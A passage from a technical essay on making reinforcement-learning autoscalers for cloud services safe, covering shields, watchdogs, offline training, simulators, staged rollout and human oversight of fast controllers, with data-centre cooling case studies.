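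Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shield in a driving simulator. In one scenario, a car approached a junction while receiving late information about another car. The shield prevented a collision in every test and made the car brake earlier when the delay was longer. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one half-second step, 48 seconds for two steps and 167 seconds for three. With no delay it took 1.5 seconds, according to the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), which extends the work.

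The total delay in the autoscaling example is eight steps. If the computing time kept growing by a factor of 3.5 per step, computing the driving shield for that delay would take about a day. The designer would have to repeat the calculation whenever the model of the service changed.

Delay also makes a shield more restrictive. On the grid, a robot collected treasure while avoiding a moving child. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. None of these tests involved a cloud service.

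### A safe minimum for the example service

The calculation is much easier for autoscaling than for driving because extra replicas rarely make a capacity shortage worse, whereas braking can be dangerous in some traffic situations and necessary in others. A designer can therefore replace the full game-theoretic calculation with a minimum replica count that rises and falls with the load.

Suppose the last reading shows 700 requests a second, and the designer assumes that load can rise by at most 50 per step. Without delay, the service needs seven replicas. With a total delay of eight steps, load could reach 700 + 8 × 50 = 1,100 before a replica ordered now can help, so the safe minimum is 11. The shield also has to check the time before then:

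| Seconds from now | Highest possible load | Replicas needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 8 |
| 15 | 850 | 9 |
| 30 | 900 | 9 |
| 45 | 950 | 10 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 75 | 1,050 | 11 |
| 90 | 1,100 | 11 |

The load is already uncertain at time zero because the reading is two steps old. Suppose nine replicas are running and two more will be ready, one in 45 seconds and the other in 75. This meets or exceeds the number needed in every row of the table. If the policy proposes removing one replica, the shield rejects the removal and keeps the current plan, because the service would have eight replicas in 15 seconds, when it might need nine. The shield would let the policy add replicas, since that cannot cause a shortage.

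This protection requires four extra replicas, and it works only if the growth limit is right. Suppose load rises by 100 requests a second at each step. The shield raises its minimum after each increase, but it always allows for 400 requests a second of growth over eight steps when the real growth is 800. After two minutes, capacity is 400 requests a second too low, and it stays that far below load while the growth continues, adding 6,000 requests to the queue every 15 seconds.

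A sudden jump in load causes a similar failure. If load goes from 700 to 1,400 requests a second in one step, 11 replicas leave 300 requests a second unanswered. The shield detects the jump 30 seconds later, raises the minimum to 18 and launches seven more replicas. These start serving two minutes after the jump, when 36,000 requests are waiting. If a separate rate limit allows only two additions per decision, the last of the seven starts 45 seconds later.

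A very high growth limit avoids these shortages but requires many more replicas. At a load of 700, a limit of 200 per step would require 23 replicas, while a limit of 700 per step would require 63, nine times as many as the current load needs.

When load grows faster than the model allows, the service may enter a state for which the shield has no safe action. Cano Córdoba lists this as a limitation of the method because the shield's behaviour in such states is undefined. The same problem arises if the safe minimum is 11 replicas but the operator has set a maximum of 10. The designer must decide in advance what the controller should do in these cases. For example, it could add as many replicas as the other limits allow and hand control to a simpler rule.

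### Watchdogs that hand over control

Whereas a shield checks individual actions, a watchdog monitors the learned controller, its data and the service, and switches to a fallback controller, such as the HPA, when something goes wrong.

Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, describe a framework from Microsoft and university researchers for running learned controllers safely on cloud servers. Each controller manages something on a single machine, such as processor speed or memory. Because it learns from whatever customers happen to be running, its developers cannot fully test the resulting model beforehand. SOL therefore requires them to include checks for four kinds of failure:

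- **Bad data.** The controller discards measurements that break stated assumptions, because even a small amount of bad data can corrupt a model that is still learning.
- **Poor predictions.** The controller keeps comparing its model's predictions with what happens, and stops using them while accuracy is low.
- **Delays.** A busy server can pause the controller, so that it acts on a prediction about conditions that have already changed. SOL detects the pause and informs the controller.
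- **Harm to the server or its users.** If performance or reliability suffers for any reason, the controller disables itself.

One of Wang and colleagues' controllers uses reinforcement learning to run processors above their normal speed when this would help a customer's program. When they deliberately caused a failure, power use rose by 18% with SOL's safeguards and by 268% without them. SOL also lets operators stop any controller and undo its changes without knowing how it works.

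An autoscaler could use the same four checks. It could reject a reading that shows traffic falling from 700 requests a second to zero in one step, unless other measurements confirm it. If the policy comes with a model of the service, the watchdog could compare predicted and measured utilisation. It could discard any decision that took too long to compute. It could also check for load growing faster than the shield assumes, which would reveal the mistake in the earlier example after about 30 seconds, well before the shortage reached its full size.

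The main difference is that an autoscaler takes longer to recover than SOL's processor-speed controller, which acts once a second and can lower the speed again almost at once. When an autoscaler's watchdog hands over to the HPA, any replicas the HPA orders still need 90 seconds to start. If the watchdog waits for an SLO violation, users have slow service for at least two minutes. It is better to hand over as soon as running and pending replicas fall below the safe minimum, even though this will cause some unnecessary handovers. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar trigger for controllers still in training, switching to a simple, trusted policy when the system enters an unsafe region.

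The fallback also has to suit the fault. The HPA is a reasonable replacement for a policy that has started making bad decisions, but it cannot correct false measurements that both controllers receive. In that case, it is often safer to keep the current number of replicas until the measurements are accurate again. Any fallback must account for the replicas the policy has already requested, or it may request them again.

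Returning control to the policy too early can make the replica count oscillate. Suppose the policy removes too many replicas, the HPA restores them, and the watchdog hands control back as soon as the service is healthy. The policy will probably make the same cut again. To prevent this, the watchdog can require a long period of normal operation before it returns control. After several handovers, it can keep the policy switched off until an engineer has found the cause.

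## Training before the controller touches live traffic

A shield or a watchdog limits the harm a policy can do while it learns on a live service. Engineers can avoid more of that harm by training the policy on logs or in a simulator before it controls anything.

### The cost of learning live

Qiu and colleagues used untrained FIRM controllers to manage 16 kinds of cloud workload and compared them with Kubernetes' own rule-based autoscalers, the HPA and the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA), which sets each pod's processor and memory limits. Each training episode lasted 100 decisions.

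| Training episodes | SLO violations, compared with the rules | Processor utilisation, compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 times as many | 32.3% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 times as many | 42.9% lower |
| 201–300 | 12.7 times as many | 22.1% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 times as many | 10.0% lower |

The rules caused five violations per 100 episodes. At that rate they would have caused 20 over the whole period, while the learning controllers caused about 500. The controllers also left more capacity idle, so they had too much at some times and too little at others. They earned more reward than the rules only after about 400 episodes, which would take almost a week at one decision every 15 seconds.

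### Learning from the rules' logs

A service that the HPA already scales has a log of past situations, scaling decisions and results. Some algorithms, including DDPG, which FIRM and AWARE use, can learn from another controller's decisions. PPO, which Pramono and colleagues describe as the preferred algorithm for autoscaling, needs data from its own current policy, so engineers who use it usually train it in a simulator.

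The main danger of learning from logs is overvaluing actions that don't appear in them. Suppose the HPA goes to six replicas whenever four are at 90% utilisation. The logs then contain many examples of that choice and none of going to three, five or eight. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, still produces an estimate for each untried action, and some of those estimates are too high. If three untried actions would each earn a reward of 100 and the critic estimates them at 92, 97 and 111, training moves the actor towards the action estimated at 111.

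The error then spreads because the critic estimates each state's value partly from the estimated value of the action the policy would take next. One inflated estimate therefore raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 added at every step can grow to 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10. A controller learning from a fixed log can't try the action and correct the estimate, as a controller learning live eventually would. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this build-up as the reason offline methods need special safeguards.

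Logs from a rule-based autoscaler make the problem worse because the rule almost always takes the same action in a given situation. A year of HPA decisions at 15-second intervals is about two million entries, yet it may include no case where five replicas were running when the formula gave six. The stabilisation window adds some variety by keeping surplus replicas running for several minutes after load falls, so the log shows the effect of too much capacity fairly well. Shortages occur mostly during surges, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having few replicas from the effect of the surge.

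Engineers can deliberately vary the allocations a controller sees in training. *Reclaimer* (Fettes, Karanth and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that sets CPU limits for microservices. For the first 36 hours of training, a threshold-based autoscaler made the decisions, with random changes of up to 5%. For the next 14 hours, a second network often adjusted the learned policy's proposals by up to 10%, looking for the smallest allocation with at least an 80% estimated chance of meeting the latency target. In most situations this network learned to predict only the overall violation rate, regardless of the proposed allocation, so the service kept moving between meeting and missing its target. This produced useful data about the boundary. The load was artificial, but on a live service the second phase would have slowed real requests.

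Small changes are also harder to make because replicas can only be added or removed whole. With ten replicas, a 5% change would be half a replica, so the smallest possible trial is a 10% change. Adding one replica costs a little money. Removing one when all ten are 70% busy raises the other nine to 78%, which is usually harmless in steady traffic but not at the start of a surge.

### Staying close to logged actions

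Offline reinforcement learning methods reduce overvaluation by keeping the policy or the critic's estimates close to the data. AWARE adds a model that generates actions like those logged in similar situations, so the critic mostly compares actions that resemble the logged ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that aren't in the log, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from logged actions.

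The method of Zhan and colleagues penalises distance from the log directly. Leaving out a term specific to cooling, its policy maximises

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The policy is trained to maximize λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a is the logged action in state s, π(s) is the policy's action and Q is the critic's estimate. The designer sets λ to decide how far to trust the critic beyond the logged evidence. For example, if each replica below the logged number raises λQ by 1, removing d replicas changes the score by d − d², which is highest at half a replica. If λ is four times as large, the change is 4d − d², and the best choice is to remove two replicas.

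A policy that stays very close to the HPA cannot do much better than the HPA. Zhan and colleagues criticise existing offline methods for being too conservative in this way, particularly when data are limited. Staying close to the log doesn't guarantee safety either, because the log may include the HPA's mistakes and the policy may repeat them in conditions where they do more harm.

### Estimating a policy's performance without running it

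Before handing over control, an operator would like to know how the new policy would have performed. Off-policy evaluation tries to calculate this from decisions that a different controller made. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

V = (1/n)·Σ wᵢ·Gᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Gᵢ is the total reward of logged sequence i, and n is the number of sequences. The weight wᵢ is the product of one ratio for each decision in the sequence. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the old controller's probability of choosing it.

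Suppose the old controller follows the HPA formula 90% of the time and adds one extra replica the other 10%, while the new policy always adds the extra replica. For single decisions, a tenth of the log is usable, and each usable entry gets a weight of ten. But in the example service a decision takes eight steps to show its effects, so a fair test needs eight matching decisions in a row. The probability of that is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. At 5,760 decisions a day, such a run would occur about once every 48 years on average.

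If the old controller never varies its action, the method gives no estimate for a policy that acts differently. Engineers can use the critic or a fitted model of the service instead, which avoids the tiny probabilities but brings back the risk of overvaluation. Human decisions can also distort the estimate. If engineers add replicas before a product launch, extra replicas and slow responses appear together in the log because both accompany heavy traffic. An evaluation that doesn't account for the launch may attribute the slow responses to the replicas.

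Even an accurate estimate describes only the conditions in the log, so a policy that fails in a surge larger than any recorded one can still score well. Zhan and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to choose among trained models, but they also inspected each model's proposed actions on real data before giving it control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) lists evaluation and learning from offline data among the main difficulties of live trials that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane ran at two buildings. The trials reduced energy use at the two buildings by about 9% and 13%.

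### Simulators and replayed traffic

Autoscaling has an advantage over many control problems because the number of incoming requests depends very little on the number of replicas. Engineers can therefore replay yesterday's traffic against a new policy and simulate only the service's response.

*VASIM* (Pavlenko, Saur and colleagues) describes a Microsoft tool that replays recorded processor use and counts idle capacity, shortages and scaling actions. The tool is meant for comparing algorithms and tuning their settings. It completed 10,000 runs with different settings in less than an hour on one 96-processor machine. Its decisions closely matched those of a real system over about three days. The one notable difference was that a temporary error, which the simulation did not include, stopped the real system from scaling down after 20 hours.

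Recorded processor use stops at 100% during a shortage, as in the earlier example, so the worst surges appear much smaller in the training data than they were. Replaying the recorded requests avoids this, although people who give up or retry when a service is slow still change the traffic a little.

The simulator then needs a model of latency. In M/M/1, a common textbook model of a single queue, average response time is 1 ÷ (capacity − load). For a replica that can handle 100 requests a second, this gives 33 milliseconds at 70 requests a second and 200 milliseconds at 95. The formula describes a queue in steady state. A simulator that recalculates it at every step ignores requests already waiting, so latency returns to 33 milliseconds as soon as load falls back to 70. The example service still had 54,000 requests waiting when its new replicas started. A policy trained in this simulator would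 not learn how long a backlog lasts.

Simulators tend to leave out other causes of trouble as well:

- Contention: a simulated replica usually adds a fixed amount of capacity. On a real machine, replicas compete for memory bandwidth and processor cache, so the tenth may add much less than the second.
- Slow tails: if every simulated replica starts in exactly 90 seconds, the policy learns to order capacity 90 seconds ahead. If one real start in 20 takes five minutes, an order for seven replicas has a 30% chance of including at least one late arrival.
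- Start-up failures: a real replica may never start, because of a quota, a missing file or a faulty release.

Designers can vary startup times, drop measurements and make some starts fail at random during training, but this prepares the policy only for the faults they anticipated. They can also fit a model of the service to its logs and train the policy on it, as DeepScaling does. Such a model is least reliable for actions that the logs don't contain.

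*SAIR* directly tested the gap between simulation and reality by rebuilding the FIRM and AWARE policies, training them in M/M/1 simulators and then running them unchanged on real GPUs. In simulation, training had cut the violation rate for a text-generation service from about 40% to 21%. On the real system, the FIRM policy never changed its starting allocation. The AWARE policy scaled only occasionally, and during bursts its 99th-percentile latency reached 556 milliseconds against a target of 200.

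The test runs lasted only two minutes, and the FIRM policy stayed within the target because the starting allocation happened to be enough. A violation rate of 21% also means the policies were weak before the transfer. The rebuilt AWARE policy used PPO instead of DDPG and had none of AWARE's monitoring or retraining, so the result is evidence about simple queue simulators, not about AWARE as a whole.

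Running real software on a test machine avoids some of these gaps. *KIS-S* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2025) trained an autoscaler for image-recognition services on a real Kubernetes cluster with artificial traffic. The cluster was a single machine with one GPU, and only one of its three GPU replicas could run at a time. This avoided competition for the GPU, but the policy could not learn what a second working GPU replica would add, so training relied partly on synthetic feedback.

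The KIS-S policy also receives a label for the current traffic pattern and its position within the training episode, and a live service could not supply either. The tests used the same four traffic patterns as training. KIS-S reduced 95th-percentile latency by a factor of up to 6.7 compared with running on CPUs alone, but much of that gain could come simply from using a GPU.

### How AWARE moves from logs to live control

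AWARE combines learning from logs with learning live, and uses reward thresholds to move between them:

1. The HPA and VPA control the service while AWARE records each state, action and reward. The policy trains on these records but does not act.
2. When the average recent reward reaches a first threshold, the policy takes control and keeps learning from its own actions.
3. When the average reaches a second threshold and varies little between episodes, learning stops and the policy only makes decisions.
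4. If the average later falls below the second threshold, or the variation grows too large, learning starts again. For high-stakes services, the HPA and VPA can take over while the policy retrains.

Qiu and colleagues set the first threshold at 130, roughly what the rules earned per episode. While the HPA and VPA are in control, the recorded rewards come from their decisions, so reaching the threshold does not show that the policy has caught up with the rules, although Qiu and colleagues describe the handover that way. When they raised the threshold, the measured reward never reached it, and the rules stayed in charge indefinitely. An operator who wants to know whether the policy is ready needs a separate test, such as off-policy evaluation or a simulator.

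With this preparation, the policy caused 16.9 times fewer SLO violations before it finished training than one that learned live from the start. Processor utilisation was 47.5% higher and memory utilisation was 39.2% higher. In these tests, the preparation prevented most of the early harm, but some remained because the policy still explores after the handover.

#### What an average reward can hide

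An average-reward threshold does not limit how badly a policy performs at its worst. Take the FIRM reward from earlier with equal weights, a latency target of 100 milliseconds, and processor and memory as the resources. A rule that always meets the target with utilisations of 35% and 25% earns 1.3 per step, or 130 over a 100-step episode. A second policy meets the target for 90 steps with utilisations of 45% and 35%, earning 1.4 per step. For the other ten steps, latency is one second and utilisations are 90% and 70%, which earns 0.9 per step. This policy's total is 135, so it outscores the rule and passes the test even though latency is ten times the target for a tenth of the episode.

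AWARE's check on variation compares whole episodes with one another, so it would also miss this if the same failure occurred in every episode. An operator can add a separate limit on violations, or on the longest run of them, and refuse the handover when the policy exceeds it. Applying that limit requires a good estimate of how the policy behaves under heavy load, where logs and simulators are weakest.

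#### When to retrain

*Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (2020), a survey, warns that policies trained offline tend to become obsolete. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, changing the size of the files a service handled reduced a trained policy's reward by 12.8%, and recovery took about 70 episodes. Moving from light to heavy traffic reduced it by 21.8%, and recovery took 107 episodes. At 100 decisions per episode and 15 seconds per decision, 107 episodes take almost two days.

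AWARE started retraining when its reward fell by 5, or about 2.6%. With a smaller threshold, it retrained constantly and never settled. As the threshold grew, its results approached those of a policy that never retrained. At the chosen threshold, AWARE had 3.1 times fewer SLO violations during the changes than a policy without retraining, and its reward was 3.6% below that of a fully retrained policy.

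AWARE's retraining trigger responds only after harm has happened. It checks rewards at the end of each episode, so a fault on the example service could last up to 25 minutes before the first check. It also can't distinguish a poor policy from an outside cause such as a failed database, and a policy retrained during such an outage may learn that adding replicas never helps.

Nguyen, Wang and Lorido-Botran propose a similar sequence for managing data centres with renewable energy. The new controller trains on logs from any existing controller, keeps learning after deployment, and continues to add new data to its training set.

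#### Adapting to a new application

AWARE also tries to shorten retraining through meta-learning. A recurrent network takes 20 of an application's highest-reward past episodes and summarises them as 64 numbers, which become an extra input to the policy. Applications with similar traffic and similar responses to added resources get similar summaries, so the policy can apply what it learned on one to another. The policy adapted 5.5 times faster than with transfer learning, which starts from a policy trained on a different application.

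These results come from a test cluster, despite the words "Production Cloud Systems" in the paper's title. Qiu and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic applications by randomly combining 16 pieces of typical cloud workloads, and drove them with recorded traffic from Microsoft Azure. They trained the meta-learner on 800 applications and tested it on the other 200. Because every application combines the same 16 pieces, the tests measure how well AWARE adapts to new combinations of those pieces. Qiu and colleagues say that an application outside this range would still need more training.

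### Evidence from data-centre cooling

Operators of data-centre cooling face a similar problem, since they want to save energy without letting the servers overheat. They have tried both controllers trained in simulators and controllers trained on logs, and have run both kinds on live equipment.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller for data centre airflow that was trained entirely in simulation. Each simulated run starts from a recorded state of a real building. The simulator predicts the results of many possible airflow settings, and the controller learns from the best ones. Engineers can also simulate weather and server loads that the logs don't include. In a live pilot that began in 2021, the controller cut fan energy by an average of 20% and water use by 4%, while temperatures stayed within their limits.

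Meta's simulator uses the physics of heat and air, plus details of each building. Autoscaler designers have no equally stable equations to use, because a new software release can change how much work each request needs.

Zhan and colleagues trained only on logs because they considered accurate cooling simulators too hard to build. The logs contained 15 to 20 months of data from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China, with a reading every five minutes. As with the HPA, conventional controllers had produced the logs, so the range of actions was narrow.

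To get more out of the data, they built physical knowledge into a model of each room, linking each temperature sensor to nearby sensors and to the cooling units that affect it. The model predicts changes both forwards and backwards in time, and training penalises disagreement between the two predictions. This discourages the policy from choosing actions that seem good only because of an inconsistent prediction.

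The data centre's operator first allowed the policy to control four cooling units per room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Over 2,000 hours, the policy used 14% to 21% less cooling energy relative to server energy than the standard controllers, with no breach of the temperature limit. Some comparisons covered only a few hours, and the trials with every unit took place months after the baseline measurements. But the policy also did better in two-week trials with four units.

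In separate tests on 22 servers, CQL saved energy but did poorly at keeping temperatures within the limit. A method designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions can still break a limit if nothing enforces that limit. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions as they arose. This system had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties in the reward. According to the review, the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

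These are some of the best live results for offline training, but cooling is more forgiving than autoscaling in one respect. The policy controlled four units while the standard controllers ran the rest of the room and could make up for some of its mistakes. An autoscaler that sets the only replica count for a service has no such backup. An operator could create one by splitting the traffic between two groups of replicas and letting the policy scale only one.

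### Learning from stored episodes with a language model

*SAIR* is designed for new services, which have no logs, and relies on the general knowledge its language model already has. At each decision, the model receives the current measurements and up to 15 past episodes, each with a situation, an action and its reward. SAIR prioritizes episodes that resemble the current situation and turned out better than expected. The model proposes the next action from these examples, and its weights never change.

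Removing SAIR's stored episodes raised 99th-percentile latency on a text-generation service by 16.8%. SAIR keeps only episodes with positive rewards, which excludes about 30% of its decisions. Storing the failures as well raised latency by 12.1%. But in steady traffic, repeating the stored action from the most similar situation worked about as well as querying the language model. After load rose by 70%, querying the model led to far fewer timeouts in two of three paired runs.

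SAIR took about a minute to match the performance of a version with stored experience. The test used steady traffic and an adequate starting allocation, so early mistakes did little harm. According to the paper, controllers trained offline should do better where plenty of logs exist.

SAIR still experiments on the live service. At first it replaces 15% of the model's decisions with random actions, because language models do not reliably explore on their own. This share is multiplied by 0.95 after each decision until it reaches its minimum of 5%, where it stays. That takes 22 decisions, or 11 minutes at the default interval of 30 seconds. At 2,880 decisions a day, the minimum share amounts to about 144 random actions, although waiting periods between scaling actions cancel some of them.

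A validator limits each action to a change of at most two replicas and keeps between one and eight running at each stage. It doesn't check whether the remaining capacity can handle the current load, so a random action could cut a stage from two replicas to one during a surge, halving its capacity. A shield that enforces a safe minimum would block that action.

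## What people approve, watch and override

After a policy has done well on logs and in a simulator, someone has to decide how much of a live service it may control. People can't approve every action individually. A controller that acts every 15 seconds makes 5,760 decisions a day, so a company running one on each of a hundred services would have 576,000 to approve daily. At ten seconds each, that would take 1,600 hours, or 200 people working eight-hour shifts.

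Waiting for approval would also harm users. Suppose an engineer takes a minute to approve each order. When load on the example service jumps from 700 to 1,400 requests a second, the new replicas start a minute later and another 24,000 requests join the queue.

People often supervise AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, more closely than they supervise autoscalers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An autoscaler takes ten steps in two and a half minutes, so its engineers set limits in advance, approve new versions of the policy and a few exceptional actions, and stop the controller when it misbehaves.

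### Setting limits and approving exceptions

Good limits are hard to write down. In the building-cooling trials that Mankowitz describes, facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Some limits conflicted, so at times no action satisfied them all. Others ruled out actions that the existing rule-based controller took. The engineers found these by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions, and then relaxed them.

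Autoscaler operators can make the same comparison by replaying the HPA's past decisions against the proposed limits. A limit that would have blocked an increase the service needed is probably too tight.

Some actions are rare and important enough for a person to approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. For an autoscaler, these might include raising the maximum replica count or removing more than half the replicas at once. The same report describes software from LangChain that lets a reviewer approve, reject or edit a proposed action. An engineer could then raise the maximum by less than the controller proposed.

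A request for approval should be quick to answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the request name the outcome at stake, ask a question that can be answered in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the system can't decide. An autoscaler's request might read: "Forecast load needs 60 replicas by 09:00, but the maximum is 50. Raise it to 60 until noon? The extra cost needs your approval."

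### Releasing a policy in stages

A new controller can start by recommending changes without applying them. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes an "Off" mode in which the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA) calculates a target and upper and lower bounds for each container's resources, but only stores them for engineers to read. Microsoft advises teams new to the VPA to start with this mode in production clusters. Many teams never move beyond recommendations, according to Punniyamoorthy and colleagues, because applying one has usually meant restarting pods. The "Initial" mode is a middle step that applies recommendations only to new pods.

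Engineers can review a memory limit once a week, but they can't apply a new replica count by hand every 15 seconds. For replica counts, the equivalent stage is shadow mode, in which the policy runs on live data and the system records the policy's decisions without carrying them out. AWS's predictive scaling, which forecasts load and orders capacity ahead of time, defaults to a forecast-only mode of this kind, according to AWS's *PredictiveScalingConfiguration*.

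While a policy is in this mode, AWS estimates how it would have affected availability and cost. According to AWS's *Evaluate your predictive scaling policies*, customers can choose an evaluation period from two days to eight weeks, with a default of two weeks. The guide also warns that the results are likely to be biased if the policy has already controlled capacity during that period, because it has influenced the data used to judge it. Engineers should therefore finish this evaluation before giving the policy any control.

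AWS uses the same calculation as the HPA formula to estimate how much capacity a service needed, so an estimate based on processor use can be too low when the machines are fully busy. For the example service's jump to 1,400 requests a second, the estimate would be 15 replicas instead of the 20 needed. A forecast of 15 would therefore look accurate even though 15 replicas would have been too few for the surge.

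Shadow mode also hides mistakes that build up over several decisions, like those of the earlier policy that removed two replicas at a time until the service ran short. Because the HPA keeps 20 replicas running, each proposal to remove two seems to leave a safe 18. Engineers can catch these mistakes by simulating the replica count that the policy's past decisions would have produced, with realistic start-up delays.

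Before the policy takes control, that simulated count should stay above the safe minimum through at least one full week and the busiest traffic on record. The policy's projected violations and cost should also compare well with those of a tuned HPA. These results depend on a model of the service, so engineers should test that model too.

Mankowitz describes a test in which engineers changed one action in a recorded situation and checked whether the model's prediction moved in the expected direction. At low load, for example, running one chiller should use less energy than running two. Early models' predictions didn't depend on the actions, yet they were accurate on the logs because the old controller had rarely varied its actions. The average score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. For an autoscaler, engineers could hold load at 1,400 requests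 a second and check that predicted latency falls when replicas increase from 14 to 20.

In the next stage, the learned controller manages a small share of traffic or runs only on some days. In the building trials, the learned controller and the rules ran on alternate days for three months. The engineers discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. An autoscaler trial could work the same way, leaving out the minutes when replicas requested by the previous controller are still starting.

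A trial without outages is weak evidence about rare failures. A policy with a 10% chance of causing an outage each day would still have a 4% chance of getting through 30 days without one. Thirty days without an outage therefore rule out only rates above about one outage every ten days, with roughly 95% confidence. Ruling out more than one outage a year would take about 1,100 outage-free days on one service, or 11 days on each of a hundred services if their failures were independent. They may not be, because a fault in a shared policy can affect every service at once. It is safer to move a few services at a time to a new version and keep the rest on the old one.

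If the trial goes badly, engineers need to restore the old controller along with any settings that the new one changed. For example, AWS predictive scaling can raise a group's maximum capacity when a forecast exceeds it. With a 10% buffer, a forecast of 50 machines raises the maximum from 40 to 55. According to AWS's *How predictive scaling works*, the higher maximum stays until someone resets it by hand. Switching off predictive scaling would therefore leave the service with a higher spending limit than its operator chose.

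### How Google's cooling system moved to direct control

Google's data-centre cooling went through several of these stages. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on historical sensor data to predict energy efficiency. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would stay within operating limits. In a live test that switched the recommendations on and off, the system reduced cooling energy by 40%.

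At this stage, operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from them, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they also said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much energy without manual work. Google then gave a new system direct control of the cooling. It acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is a twentieth as often as the example autoscaler.

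The AI system checks each action against constraints that operators wrote, and the local control system checks the action again before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the conventional rules then take over gradually to avoid a sudden change.

Google also gave the system a narrower operating range at first, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. Energy performance was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Because the baseline came from an earlier period, other changes at the data centres could explain part of the gain.

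The later building trials were stricter about who could turn the AI on. Rule-based control was the default, and the AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either side could also switch the AI off by hand, and Trane then had to turn it back on.

It is unclear whether the Google system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the building trials as reinforcement learning but not the data centres, because it found no public first-hand source that rules out ordinary predictive control. Mankowitz says only that the two systems' core algorithms were similar. The distinction matters little for human supervision, since operators had to supervise automatic decisions in both cases.

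### Whether people can supervise a fast controller

An engineer is usually too slow to stop an overload. Suppose the policy fails to react when load jumps to 1,400 requests a second. An alarm sounds after one minute, and an engineer takes ten more to log in, find the problem and order replicas, which then need 90 seconds to start. By then, 300,000 requests are waiting, compared with 54,000 when the autoscaler responds normally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends placing human checkpoints only where evidence shows intervention can still change the outcome. For an autoscaler, those cases include slow failures, such as a faulty release that pushes up the replica count over several hours.

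Frequent false alarms slow people down further. If a monitor checks every decision on a hundred services and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 576 false alarms a day, or one every two and a half minutes. With one real fault a day, only one alarm in 577 is worth attention.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them and tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. The number of approvals can then give a false impression of safety. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reviewers can be overloaded in this way, without anyone noticing, long before a failure gets through. Operators can test for this by occasionally sending reviewers a proposal they should reject, with its execution blocked.

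Fewer and better-chosen requests for human review would help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. An operator choosing between two policies should therefore compare how much review each one needs, as well as how well it performs alone.

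A reliable controller also leaves engineers with less practice, so the more it does by itself, the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. An engineer who hasn't scaled a service by hand for two years may not know that its database slows down once there are more than 30 replicas.

There is little direct evidence of how serious this is for cloud operations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes applying Bainbridge's idea to software agents as an analogy, not a measured result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and computer systems, found no study focused on how working with such an agent affects operators over time. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research in other fields, but their proposed remedies are cheap enough to try anyway. They include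 rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and keeping up their practical skills. Regular drills in which engineers switch the policy off would give them practice and test the fallback controller.

Explanations can make supervision worse if they persuade people without helping them check anything. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people treated fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. An autoscaler could report that it "added five replicas because traffic is rising", which would be true whether the order was sensible or ignored five replicas already on the way.

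A more useful record would list the measurements and their age, the number of running and pending replicas, the limits that applied, and the utilisation the controller predicts once the new replicas start. Engineers could later compare that prediction with the actual utilisation. Punniyamoorthy and colleagues' autoscaler already records the signals, SLO conditions, constraints and chosen action for each decision. Mankowitz's team had its controller predict energy use over a fixed period because facility managers found that easier to understand than a discounted sum.

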